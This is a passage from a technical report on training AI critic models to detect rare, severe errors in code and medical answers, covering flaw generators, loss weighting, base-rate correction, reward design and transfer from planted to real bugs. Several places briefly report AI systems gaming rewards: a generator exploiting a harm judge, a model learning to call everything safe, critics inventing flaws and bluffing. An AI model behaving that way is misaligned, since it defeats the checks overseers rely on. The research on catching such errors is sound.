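They also warn of a "tunnel-vision" strategy, in which a generator keeps producing one kind of problem. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, for example, the generator can just keep making the numbers longer. A generator of medical errors could similarly hide the same wrong dose in longer and longer calculations. They advise basing the flaws on large and varied collections of real material, and stopping before the generator has drifted far from its original instructions. Assigning a type of flaw for each answer,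 as with planted flaws, would also help, provided that each attempt is compared only with the generator's other attempts at that type.

The two models can also cycle through the same flaws. For example, the generator moves from dosing errors to omissions, the critic adapts and forgets dosing errors, and the generator returns to them. Keeping flaws from earlier generators in the critic's training data guards against this. Kim and Lee give round $i$ a weight proportional to $2^i$, so each round counts twice as much as the one before. With only three rounds, numbered 0 to 2, round 0 still supplies one-seventh of the data. After round 10, it would supply only 1 in 2,047 examples, and a rare flaw that appeared only in that round would be almost gone. Equal weights would keep round 0's share at one-eleventh. BugLab instead keeps its data fresh by discarding each example after four uses.

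People should check the generator's highest-reward flaws, because invalid ones will tend to be concentrated among them. If 10% of these flaws are invalid, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one invalid flaw. Reviewers should see the generator's statement of the flaw, since unaided people became worse at judging solutions as the sneaky prover improved, but they should be free to reject it. Some of BugLab's false reports took its developers a couple of minutes each to recognise.

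### Hard to catch and severe

None of these methods rewards the generator more for severe errors. A wrong operator counts the same in BugLab whether it spoils a log message or deletes a customer's data, and a false birthplace in a biography counts as much as a false criminal conviction. Small errors are often the hardest to notice, so a generator rewarded only for errors the critic misses may come to produce mostly small ones.

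Suppose a critic misses 80% of slightly wrong doses and 10% of tenfold overdoses. If the generator gets the same reward for every missed error, its average reward is eight times as high for a slightly wrong dose as for an overdose. If the developer multiplies the reward by the harm of the missed error, using the earlier weights of 1 and 500, the average becomes 0.8 for a slightly wrong dose and 50 for an overdose.

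Multiplying the reward by harm lets the generator raise its reward by exploiting whoever or whatever judges the harm. A judge model that overrates dramatic-sounding errors would train the generator to write them. It may be safer to make severity part of the outside check, so that $h$ is 1 only for flaws above a set level of harm. The generator then gains nothing by exaggerating harm beyond that level, and the reward favors the severe flaws that are hardest to catch.

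Harm should be judged independently of the generator and the critic where possible. The script that tests the "/safedir" flaw can also record which files an attacker can open, and a program can compare doses with thresholds for serious harm that clinicians set in advance. An omitted test or a misused citation has no such threshold, so experts would have to rate a sample from every round.

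## Oversampling and upweighting rare cases

The methods described so far give a critic new examples of severe errors. Upweighting existing examples takes little effort, and a developer with few of them will usually need some form of it, because a critic trained on data in its ordinary proportions can reach a low loss without learning the rare error at all. But upweighting adds no information about the error, and it inflates the critic's estimates of how likely an error is.

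### Ways of adding weight

Suppose a developer has one severe error for every 2,000 sound answers and wants a critic that gives each answer a probability of being bad. The developer can repeat each error in the training data, which is called oversampling, or multiply the critic's loss on it. If errors make up a share $p$ of the examples and each counts $w$ times, they supply

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

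of the total weight. Here $p$ is 1/2,001:

| Weight on each error | Errors' share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.8% |
| 500 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 50% |

Repeating errors and multiplying their weight have the same average effect on a training step, but can behave differently in practice. Without repetition, about 98% of batches of 32 answers would contain no error, so a multiplier of 2,000 would produce many small steps and an occasional very large one. Many developers cap step size, which would cancel much of the added weight. Repetition avoids this by spreading the errors over nearly all batches.

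When there are many types of error, each can have its own weight. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) does this for a language model that extracts coded information from patients' own words. An example can contain several codes, and its weight is $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples of its rarest code. Applied to a critic, this would give an answer with a common error and a rare one the weight of the rare one. Pure inverse weights can become extreme, so the developers used a smoother version, in which the weight is proportional to

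$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{n}}$$

With $\beta = 0.999$, a type with 10 examples gets about 100 times the weight of a type with 10,000, instead of 1,000 times.

Focal loss weights examples by difficulty. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced it for finding objects in images, where easy background regions supplied most of the loss. If $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the loss is

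$$-\alpha(1-q)^{\gamma}\log q$$

where $\alpha$ is an ordinary class weight and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the loss favours hard examples. Suppose the critic gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of the 2,000 sound answers and 0.1 on the error. Under the standard loss, the sound answers supply about 90% of the total. With $\gamma = 2$ and no class weight, they supply about 0.1%.

*Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) used focal loss because language models trained on unbalanced database tasks reached high accuracy but ranked positive cases poorly against negative ones. Focal loss poses a particular risk for critics when reviewers have overlooked a severe error and labelled the answer good. A critic that rightly suspects the error gives that label a low probability, so focal loss treats the answer as a hard example and trains the critic more strongly towards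 the wrong label.

A developer can also weight errors by harm instead of rarity. If missing a severe error does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the error gets a weight of 1,000, while a rare but trivial error gets no extra weight.

### Ten cases are still ten cases

Repeating ten errors 200 times each produces 2,000 training examples but adds no new kinds of error. If all ten are tenfold overdoses, upweighting them won't train the critic to detect an omitted medical test, however large the weight.

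*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) makes this limit precise for logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a fixed set of features. When the outcome is very rare, the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of positive cases, not the total number of cases. A hundred errors among 200,000 answers therefore give estimates about as precise as a hundred among 2 million. To halve the standard error, the developer needs 400 errors.

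Wang also proved that repeating the positive cases can make the estimates less precise, and it takes more computation. Discarding most of the negative cases loses almost no precision, provided that the remaining negatives still greatly outnumber the positives. Training on the reduced set without weights and correcting the result afterwards is better than weighting the remaining negatives to make up for the discarded ones.

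These results may not carry over fully to language models, which learn their own features. A critic learns from sound answers which unusual-looking answers are harmless, so discarding sound answers could do more damage than it does in Wang's model.

Upweighting can't repair bad labels either, although it may seem to. Recall that if reviewers notice a share $r$ of errors of some kind, the simplest critic learns to give such answers a probability of $r$. If the answers labelled bad count $w$ times, the critic learns

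$$\frac{wr}{wr + 1 - r}$$

instead. With $r = 0.1$ and $w = 2{,}000$, this is 99.6%, so the critic now reports errors that reviewers usually miss. But if reviewers wrongly mark 1% of some kind of sound answer as bad, the critic learns to give those answers a probability of 95%. Removing the effect of the weight brings both figures back to 10% and 1%.

Weighting is most useful when the critic has enough information to learn a rare error but the error adds little to the training loss. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) supports this with an experiment on classifying biological cells, which compared standard training with several loss functions designed for rare classes. Among 19 rare cell types, those with the fewest training examples tended to gain most from these loss functions (correlation −0.77). The analysis excluded four types on which even the best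 loss gave poor results, because the models could hardly tell them from other cells. A critic could have the same difficulty with an error that looks almost identical to sound work.

### Weights can lose their effect

Weights may also lose their effect as a large network trains. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to separate pictures of cats and dogs, weighting either class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training but made almost no difference after 1,000 passes through the data. Predictions from networks trained with different weights matched about as often as predictions from networks that differed only in their random starting point.

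Weighting the training examples affects which mistakes a simple model makes, because the model can't fit them all. A large network can eventually fit every example, which leaves no mistakes to trade off. Theory for simpler networks suggests that the final boundary depends on the positions of the nearest examples of each class, which don't change when an example's weight is multiplied. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later formally explained why the effect of weighting fades.

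This loss of effect matters less for brief fine-tuning. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. The most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to lose their effect, whereas developers normally fine-tuned BERT for three or four. But a developer who repeats each severe error 2,000 times and makes three passes shows it to the critic 6,000 times, so the critic could easily memorise it.

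L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect, but the result then also depended on the strength of the penalty. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't preserve it. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions, so discarding sound answers may have a more lasting effect than repeating errors.

Weights also keep their effect if the developer trains only a small part of the network. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining just the last layer when it has too few parameters to fit every example. The best weight depended on both the ratio of the class sizes and the number of parameters relative to the amount of data, though developers often assume that only the ratio matters. With this weight, the model did better than one trained after discarding data, especially when examples were scarce.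 A critic that adds a small scoring layer to an otherwise fixed language model would be a similar case.

### Why 99% becomes 5%

Suppose that weighting has worked, and the critic now catches 90% of severe errors and raises false alarms on 1% of sound answers. On a balanced test set, its precision is

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.01} \approx 99\%$$

In use, with one error for every 2,000 sound answers, it catches 0.9 errors on average for every 20 false alarms:

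$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 2{,}000 \times 0.01} \approx 4\%$$

The critic is no worse than before, but it now sees far more sound answers.

Its probabilities need the same adjustment. Let $s$ be the critic's score, $\rho$ the errors' share of the total weight in training, and $\pi$ their share of answers in use. The corrected probability $s'$ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\rho/(1-\rho)}$$

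After balanced training, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is 1. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, and dividing by 2,000 gives odds of about 0.05 to 1, or a probability of about 5%. Wang's correction for discarded negatives makes the same adjustment by adding the logarithm of the share of negatives kept to the model's constant term.

The correction depends on knowing the base rate. If errors are ten times as common as the developer thinks, the score of 0.99 corresponds to a 33% chance of an error; if they are ten times as rare, it corresponds to 0.5%. The correction also assumes that the errors and the sound answers in training each resemble those the critic sees in use. If the training errors were planted and easier to spot than natural ones, adjusting for the base rate won't make the scores accurate.

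The correction also doesn't change which answers look most suspicious, because it lowers every score without changing their order. Hu (2026) found the same in *Safety-Flag* with temperature scaling, another way of adjusting a model's confidence. In six language models that judged whether content was harmful, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of their decisions.

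### When a 5% suspicion is worth reporting

A probability of 5% may still justify a report. If a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$ and a missed error costs $C_{FN}$, reporting is cheaper on average than staying silent when the probability exceeds

$$\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an error is a probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so a 5% suspicion is about 50 times the threshold. This threshold comes from the code-review formula given earlier, leaving out the effort of checking a true finding.

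The 0.1% threshold applies to the corrected probability and corresponds to a score of about 0.67 on the balanced critic's uncorrected scale. A developer who forgets the correction and reports everything scoring above 0.5 in effect treats a miss as 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Reporting everything with an uncorrected score above 0.1% treats a miss as about two million times as bad.

The same costs can help to choose between critics. Hu calculates the average cost per item as

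$$(1-\pi)\,FA + \pi\lambda\,M$$

where $FA$ is the false-alarm rate, $M$ is the share of harmful items missed, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The table applies this formula at one error per 2,000 sound answers, using the rates that Hu measured for two content moderators:

| Option | False alarms | Misses | Cost if λ = 100 | Cost if λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
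| Report nothing | 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| The critic in the example | 1% | 10% | 0.015 | 0.06 |

When misses get the lower weight relative to false alarms, reporting nothing is better than using either moderator. At the higher weight, both are worth using, and Qwen's lower miss rate outweighs its many false alarms. Hu's test items came from safety benchmarks, some of them designed to provoke false alarms, so the moderators might do better on ordinary content.

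### How much reviewers can read

The threshold is appropriate only if reviewers check every report properly. Given 200,000 sound answers and 100 with severe errors, the critic in the example makes 2,090 reports, 90 of them correct. At ten minutes each, checking the reports takes about 350 hours. That is about 1% of the time needed to check every answer, but it may still be more than the reviewers have.

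If they have 50 hours, they can check only the 300 highest-scoring reports, so the critic's ranking determines what they read instead of the cost threshold. Changing the threshold or correcting for the base rate doesn't improve the ranking. Rankings vary greatly in quality. Hu simulated sending human reviewers the half of the items on which a model was least confident. This lowered Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the remaining half from 13.6% to 4.4%, but OLMo's was still 24.7%.

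Long lists of false alarms can also make reviewers careless. If reviewers recognise only 40% of the true reports in the list of 2,090, they confirm 36 errors. A stricter critic with 60% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make 260 reports, 60 of them true. If reviewers recognise 90% of those, they confirm 54 errors. The critic with lower recall would then prevent more harm, and reviewing its reports would take about 43 hours.

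Precision of around 4% has already proved too low for some volunteers. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the curl project permanently closed its bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In March 2026, the security company HackerOne paused the larger Internet Bug Bounty because it received more submissions than it could assess.

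Using more models to check the reports may not solve this problem. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to argue against the finding. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

Developers can change how readily a critic reports errors without retraining it. Trębacz and colleagues raised the recall of OpenAI's code reviewer, at lower precision, by instructing it to share as many findings as possible rather than only the most certain and critical problems. A team could, for example, ask for more findings on code that handles payments than on a personal notebook.

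### Severity in the reward

In reinforcement learning, developers can also give severe errors more weight. They can choose how many training prompts contain a severe flaw, how much to reward the critic for naming one or penalize it for missing one, and how much to penalize false claims. The penalty for false claims is essential because OpenAI found with CriticGPT that critics that catch more errors also tend to invent more.

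Suppose a true report earns $R$, a missed flaw costs $M$ and a false claim costs $F$. A critic that believes a flaw is real with probability $q$ gains by reporting it when

$$q > \frac{F}{R+M+F}$$

This is the same cost threshold, but $q$ depends on the training prompts. If half of them contain a severe flaw, the critic learns odds of a flaw that are 2,000 times the odds in use. To make it start reporting at a real probability of 0.1%, the developer should set $F$ to twice $R + M$, even though a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, because the choice of prompts already gives severe flaws more than enough weight. Real critics won't follow this calculation exactly, but it shows how easily a developer can count severity twice.

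*SA-DRL* (2026) trains a ransomware detector, which isn't a language model, using a reward function that subtracts 2.0 for missed ransomware and 0.5 for a false alarm. Compared with a reward that didn't distinguish between the two errors, this reduced misses by 43% and raised the false-alarm rate by 0.20 percentage points. With the same changes, the critic in the example would raise about 93 more false alarms for each additional error it caught. That is worthwhile if a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, provided that reviewers have time to check the extra alarms.

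In language-model training, a larger reward can have no effect. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used form of the group comparison described earlier, takes the difference between each critique's reward and the group average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight critiques catch a flaw, rewards of +500 for catching it and −500 for missing it produce the same update as +1 and −1. For the weight to have an effect, the developer has to apply it after this division or leave the division out. Even then, no weight helps if all eight critiques miss the flaw.

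Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, tested weighted rewards on a 4-billion-parameter language model that looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Half of its training examples were vulnerable functions and half their repaired versions. In an early trial, they rewarded the model for naming the correct type of weakness, and it learned to call everything safe, which was easier than identifying a flaw. They then gave larger rewards and penalties on vulnerable code, gave more weight to samples that the model seldom judged correctly, and omitted GRPO's division. Another model graded whether each analysis identified the known flaw, its location and its cause.

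| Extra weight | Both versions judged correctly | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 36.7% |
| Vulnerable code | 20.6% | 38.5% |
| Difficult samples | 20.1% | 37.3% |
| Both | 22.6% | 40.1% |

Each weight on its own produced only small gains, which could be due to chance because there were fewer than 1,000 test pairs. Using both weights together worked better. Too large a weight on vulnerable code made the results worse, possibly because the model concentrated on a few patterns that earned high rewards.

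In the published results, reinforcement learning raised the share of flaws that the fine-tuned model found from 17.3% to 28.0%, and the share of fixed functions in which it wrongly reported the repaired flaw from 5.4% to 11.6%. At one flaw per 2,000 sound functions, each additional flaw found would bring almost 1,200 additional false alarms, which isn't worthwhile even if missing a flaw is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. These increases come from the whole training method, not only the weights. Recently repaired functions are also harder to judge than most sound code, so the real number of additional false alarms would probably be lower.

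A large reward for reporting flaws can directly make a critic distrust sound work. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small code models on programs, half of them correct and half with a planted bug. The models received a reward of $b$ for answering "correct", which nobody checked, and $r$ for answering "buggy" with an input that made the program fail. If a model finds such an input with probability $p$, reporting a bug has a higher expected reward than answering "correct" when $pr > b$. No run that started with $pr > b$ ended with the model calling nearly every buggy program correct.

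Increasing $r$ much further made the models call more correct programs buggy. When $pr$ was twice $b$, they still recognised correct programs about as often as before training, but when it was three times $b$, they recognised only 45% and 52% of them. Calling a correct program buggy was never rewarded, so the reward didn't favour these false alarms directly. However, training the models to answer "buggy" on faulty programs made them more likely to give the same answer on correct ones. *ReCrit* describes a similar trade-off for critics of scientific answers. If the penalty for leaving a wrong answer uncorrected is too weak, the model has little reason to change it, but if the penalty is too strong, it may change answers without enough evidence.

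Bottman and Oblomkov found that a high reward may be needed only at first. In a logic task, they gave a model a generous reward for proven findings until it got better at proving them, then reduced the reward. The model still gave the honest verdict in at least 67% of the relevant cases, compared with at most 47% when the reward was low from the start. When they instead rewarded findings at random, with the same average reward at the start, getting better at proving them didn't increase the model's reward, and it always went back to bluffing below the threshold. A critic's developer could try starting with a high reward for severe flaws and lowering it later, as long as a test or an expert confirms each finding.

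## Transfer to real errors in code

A critic trained on manufactured flaws can fail on natural ones because the natural flaws differ in form, frequency or surrounding code. Suppose half the training answers for the "/safedir" task are short functions that check only how a path starts. In a real pull request, the flaw might take a different form, with one file checking the path correctly and another changing it afterwards. Only one pull request in thousands might contain such a flaw, and the critic would have to find it among hundreds of lines of unrelated changes.

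These mismatches affect recall and precision differently. An unfamiliar form of error mainly lowers recall. A lower error rate sharply reduces precision, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed, but doesn't change recall. Unfamiliar surrounding code can lower recall by hiding the flaw, and can add false alarms because it contains kinds of harmless code that the critic has never seen.

### Measuring form and rate separately

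He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, measured the effects of the form and rate of bugs. They fine-tuned CuBERT, a 340-million-parameter language model pre-trained on source code, to recognise Python functions that use the wrong variable. In one such bug, from a real image library, a condition tests the horizontal offset instead of the vertical one. Half of the training functions were correct, and the other half each contained a randomly inserted bug.

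The detector was nearly perfect on a balanced test set made the same way. When the researchers replaced the 336 planted bugs in that set with 336 real ones from GitHub, recall fell by 56 percentage points and precision by only 7. They then added correct functions until these outnumbered the bugs 183 to 1, and precision fell to 3%.

Precision stayed high on real bugs because half the functions tested were faulty, which limited the effect of false alarms. The paper's later results for training on planted bugs alone imply that the detector caught 35% of the real bugs and flagged about 5.4% of the sound functions. These rates give a precision of 87% when there are equal numbers of buggy and sound functions. In a set with 61,539 sound functions, they give about 3,350 false alarms for 119 bugs found.

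The loss of recall fits two earlier results. The DeepMutants detectors had poor accuracy on real bugs, and BugPilot found that bugs made on request fall into fewer types than accidental ones. The precision figures are less certain because functions with unfixed bugs count as bug-free.

### Planted bugs first, real bugs second

To improve transfer to real bugs, He and colleagues trained their detector in two phases. It first learned from about 150,000 correct functions and a copy of each with a planted bug. Because the two versions differed by only a word or two, an extra loss term pushed the model's internal representations of them apart. The detector then trained on a few hundred real bugs among many more correct functions. This second set had 626 bugs and 118,888 correct functions for wrong variables, and 872 bugs and 73,015 correct functions for wrong operators, such as "less than" in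 place of "at most".

The researchers compared this method with four others, testing all of them on real bugs from projects that the detector hadn't seen:

| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Both sets mixed together | 5.7% | 24.1% | 13.0% | 41.6% |
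| Two phases, with planted bugs in both | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Two phases, with real bugs in the second | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

When trained only on real bugs, the detector for wrong variables had too few examples and classified every function as bug-free, which is almost always right when bugs are this rare. Training on planted bugs first gives the model enough examples to learn which features of the code matter, such as which variables a function has already checked.

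Training on planted and real bugs together makes poor use of the real ones. In the mixed set for wrong-variable bugs, only about one bug in 236 was real, so the detector learned mostly from planted bugs. The set also had fewer than two sound functions for every faulty one, so the detector never learned how rare bugs are. Training on the real set last corrects both problems, because the detector adjusts to the form of real bugs and to how often they occur.

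The fourth row shows the effect of correcting the rate alone. Its second phase used planted bugs in natural proportions, and the detector became much more cautious, with higher precision but very low recall. Replacing the planted bugs with real ones improved precision and recall for both kinds of bug.

### A poor bargain if misses are catastrophic

For wrong variables, the two-phase method raised precision from 3% to 65% but cut recall from 35% to 14%. The detector went from finding 119 bugs with about 3,350 false alarms to finding 46 bugs with 25 false alarms. It therefore missed 73 more bugs and raised about 3,325 fewer false alarms, or about 46 fewer for each extra miss. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the less precise detector is far better, provided that someone can check all its warnings. The trade-off is much better for wrong operators, because recall fell by only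 5 points.

A developer can adjust either detector's reporting threshold, and lowering it trades precision for recall. Average precision compares detectors across all thresholds. Every function is ranked from most to least suspicious, and at each one that contains a real bug, precision is the share of functions up to that point that contain real bugs. Average precision is the mean of these shares. On this measure, the two-phase detector scored three to four times as high as those trained on planted bugs alone or on the mixture, so at many thresholds it would find more bugs for the same number of false alarms.

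The score for wrong variables was still only 21%, and an average can hide poor results toward the end of the ranking. A developer who needs 90% recall should compare detectors at that level, on natural cases set aside for the comparison.

The proportion of sound code in the second phase affected the ranking as well as the number of warnings. He and colleagues kept the real bugs fixed and varied the number of sound functions:

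| Sound functions per bug in the second phase | Average precision, wrong variable | Average precision, wrong operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 19.8% |
| Natural proportions (190 and 84) | 21.0% | 39.9% |

Correcting the scores for the base rate could not have achieved this, because it leaves their order unchanged. The extra functions probably help by showing the detector many kinds of odd but harmless code.

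Focal loss made much less difference than the composition of the training data. Without it, the detector for wrong variables had a precision of 64.2% and a recall of 12.8%, finding 43 bugs instead of 46. For wrong operators, precision was 3 points lower and recall slightly higher.

The number of real bugs also mattered. As the researchers enlarged the second set from nothing, recall fell at first and began to recover only at about 16% to 32% of the full set, which is very roughly 100 to 200 bugs for wrong variables. With 20 natural examples of a severe error, a developer might therefore find that the second phase makes the critic more cautious without restoring its recall, and may do better to use those examples to set the threshold.

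Two-phase training also doesn't work for every kind of bug. For swapped arguments in function calls, the second phase mostly made the detector issue fewer warnings. Precision rose from 1.3% to 73.7%, but recall fell from 39.8% to 5.7%, and average precision did not clearly improve.

### BugLab on real code

BugLab's selector chooses bugs that its detector finds hard, and its detector achieved a precision of only 2% when its developers scanned real projects. He and colleagues tested whether the selector's bugs are a better starting point than random ones. They used BugLab's own kind of detector, a graph neural network, which represents a program as a network of connected parts. The table separates flagging a faulty function from also pointing to the right place in it:

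| Training | Variable: precision | Variable: flagged | Variable: located | Operator: precision | Operator: flagged | Operator: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bugs | 1.3% | 36.3% | 15.8% | 5.6% | 42.6% | 36.5% |
| BugLab's bugs | 1.2% | 50.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% | 55.6% | 37.3% |
| Random, then real bugs | 57.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 44.6% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| BugLab's, then real bugs | 66.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 51.8% | 32.2% | 31.8% |

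Training on BugLab's bugs made the detector flag many more faulty functions but hardly helped it locate the bugs. The improvement in flagging is worth less than it seems, because a critic that calls code faulty for the wrong reason is little help to the reader.

For wrong operators, the selector showed a clear benefit only after training on real bugs. The detector that had started from the selector's bugs then found almost three times as many real bugs as the one that had started from random bugs. For wrong variables, both detectors reported almost nothing after this training, finding four and two of 336 bugs. Adversarial generation may therefore be useful preparation for training on natural examples even when it transfers badly by itself, but the evidence comes from only one kind of bug.

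### Warnings from live projects

He and colleagues also ran the two-phase detectors on the latest versions of GitHub projects that they had not used in training, 2,339 of them for swapped arguments and 1,118 for the other bugs. Two of the researchers examined 100 randomly chosen warnings of each kind:

| Kind of warning | Bugs | Code-quality issues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 50 | 10 | 40 |
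| Wrong operator | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong operator, after removing style warnings | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Swapped arguments | 17 | 3 | 80 |

The result for wrong variables is encouraging, because a detector trained mainly on planted bugs was right about half the time on current code. This check can't measure recall, since nobody knows how many bugs the projects contained.

The operator warnings show that natural training data can teach a critic to report trivial issues. Most of the 80 quality issues were comparisons that break Python's style conventions but seldom cause a failure. The detector reported them because its real training set included developers' fixes for similar comparisons. Training a critic to find severe errors therefore requires removing trivial fixes from the natural examples before the second phase.

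### Security flaws in real projects

Security flaws are a harder test because they often depend on how several parts of a program interact. *VulDeePecker* (2018) introduced an early neural network for finding them and reported that it had 86.9% precision and missed far fewer flaws than other detectors. The network was trained on two public collections, one made up largely of artificial examples.

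*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested VulDeePecker and three other detectors on real code. VulDeePecker's precision was 11.1% without retraining and 17.7% after retraining on real data. In one of the two real datasets, taken from the Chromium browser and Debian Linux, 9.2% of functions were vulnerable, so flagging functions at random would give the same precision. Across the four detectors, performance fell by an average of 73% without retraining and 54% with it.

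Two examples show how artificial and real errors can differ in form. In the artificial one, a loop moves a pointer forward and the program then frees the memory at the pointer's new position, all within about ten lines. The real one is a buffer overflow in a Linux program for network connections. The code checks the length of its input, but an earlier line has already rejected every length that could trigger the check, so the check never does anything. A critic that has learned to look for missing checks would pass this code.

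Chakraborty and colleagues found that the detectors had learned irrelevant features, such as particular variable and function names. Up to 68% of the data in existing sets were duplicates, which had inflated the published scores. The modest gain from retraining suggests that these small networks would have performed poorly even with realistic examples. Wrong labels may also have hurt their performance, because the Chromium and Debian set was labelled with the same unreliable rule as BigVul.

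Surrounding code adds to the problem. Many datasets contain only the functions that a security fix changed, while a critic in use also reads the rest of the project. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) describes Real-Vul, a dataset containing the full source code of ten projects. Four detectors lost up to 95 percentage points of precision on it. According to the conference abstract, they did particularly badly on entire codebases compared with the fixing commit alone. Whole codebases also have a much lower base rate of vulnerabilities, so these losses reflect both the lower rate and the surrounding code.

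Planting every listed type of weakness doesn't guarantee enough variety within each type. In *It Only Gets Worse*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show a detector that caught one buffer overflow but missed another that differed only in how a value reached the vulnerable line. After comparing more than 500 samples by hand, they identified four features that affect detection: values passed indirectly, calls to outside functions, values set while the program runs, and complicated branches or loops. Changing any one of these raised recall in all seven detectors. A planting pipeline could vary these features for each type of flaw, although none of the seven detectors was a large language model.

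### Generated examples of rare but dangerous weaknesses

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested how well a detector trained on one dataset finds flaws from elsewhere. Their test set, BenchVul, has 50 vulnerable and 50 repaired functions for each of the 25 weakness types ranked most dangerous by MITRE, which maintains the standard list. The table gives results for UniXcoder, a small code model, alongside the share of valid labels in its training data. Random guessing would score 50%.

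| Training data | Valid labels | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| CVEfixes | 52% | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| CleanVul | 91% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| TitanVul | Not given | 58.4% | 76.7% |

The detector with the best score on its own data did little better than chance on BenchVul. Accuracy on BenchVul rose with the share of valid labels in the training data. Training on all the public datasets together gave only 64.7% accuracy, so more data didn't make up for bad labels. The researchers built their own dataset, TitanVul, from the combined public data by using language models to remove unrelated code changes and flaws that a reader can't recognise from one function. BenchVul applies similar criteria, which may partly explain why detectors trained on TitanVul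 did so well on it.

The researchers then had language models write 100 more vulnerable functions for each of the 25 types. One model invented an application and a way to attack it, another wrote the vulnerable code, a third found and repaired the flaw, and a fourth checked both versions. Adding these examples to TitanVul raised accuracy from 76.7% to 87.4%. The gains were largest for weaknesses with few real examples. Accuracy on hard-coded credentials, meaning passwords or keys written into the program, rose from 60% to 83%.

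The test has a serious weakness as evidence that generated examples help with rare and dangerous flaws, because the same generator had also filled the gaps in the test set, BenchVul. The seven public datasets held only 21 examples of hard-coded credentials, so the generator must have written at least 29 of the 50 vulnerable test functions of that type. No function appears in both the training and test sets, but the detector could still have learned the generator's style along with the flaw. Scores on the natural test functions alone would show whether it did, but the rarest types have too few of them for a precise answer.

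BenchVul is also balanced, so it doesn't test how detectors perform when flaws are rare. If the improved detector's 12.6% error rate were the same for vulnerable and repaired functions, then at one flaw per 2,000 sound functions it would raise almost 290 false alarms for each flaw it found.

### Larger language models

The detectors described so far have at most 3 billion parameters, and most are far smaller. The base rate affects models of any size, but the loss of recall on real bugs may not occur in large ones. Large models have been trained on a great deal of real code, including bugs and their fixes, so they depend less on planted examples for learning to recognize flaws. For example, training CriticGPT on planted bugs seems to have helped it with natural ones too.

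A different risk with large models is that they may have seen the test cases before. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) fine-tunes three models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on each of five vulnerability datasets. It then tests them on older flaws, some of which overlap with the training data, and on flaws published too late to have leaked into it. A model that does well on the overlapping cases and worse on the later ones has probably memorised answers.

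A model may also learn which kinds of code tend to be vulnerable instead of what makes code vulnerable. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) trains five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, once on vulnerable functions with their patched versions and once on vulnerable functions with unrelated non-vulnerable code. A developer could train a critic both ways and test whether it can tell new flawed code from its repaired version. If the critic can tell flawed code from sound code only when the two are unrelated, it is probably reacting to the topic of the code.

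### Planted and real flaws in one contest

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested automated systems on software that contained planted flaws and, unavoidably, natural ones. At the semifinal, according to DARPA (2024), the systems found 22 planted flaws and one real bug, in the database program SQLite3. The final took place a year later, with seven teams. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

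| | Planted flaws | Real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 63 | Unknown |
| Found | 54 | 18 |
| Patched | 43 | 11 |

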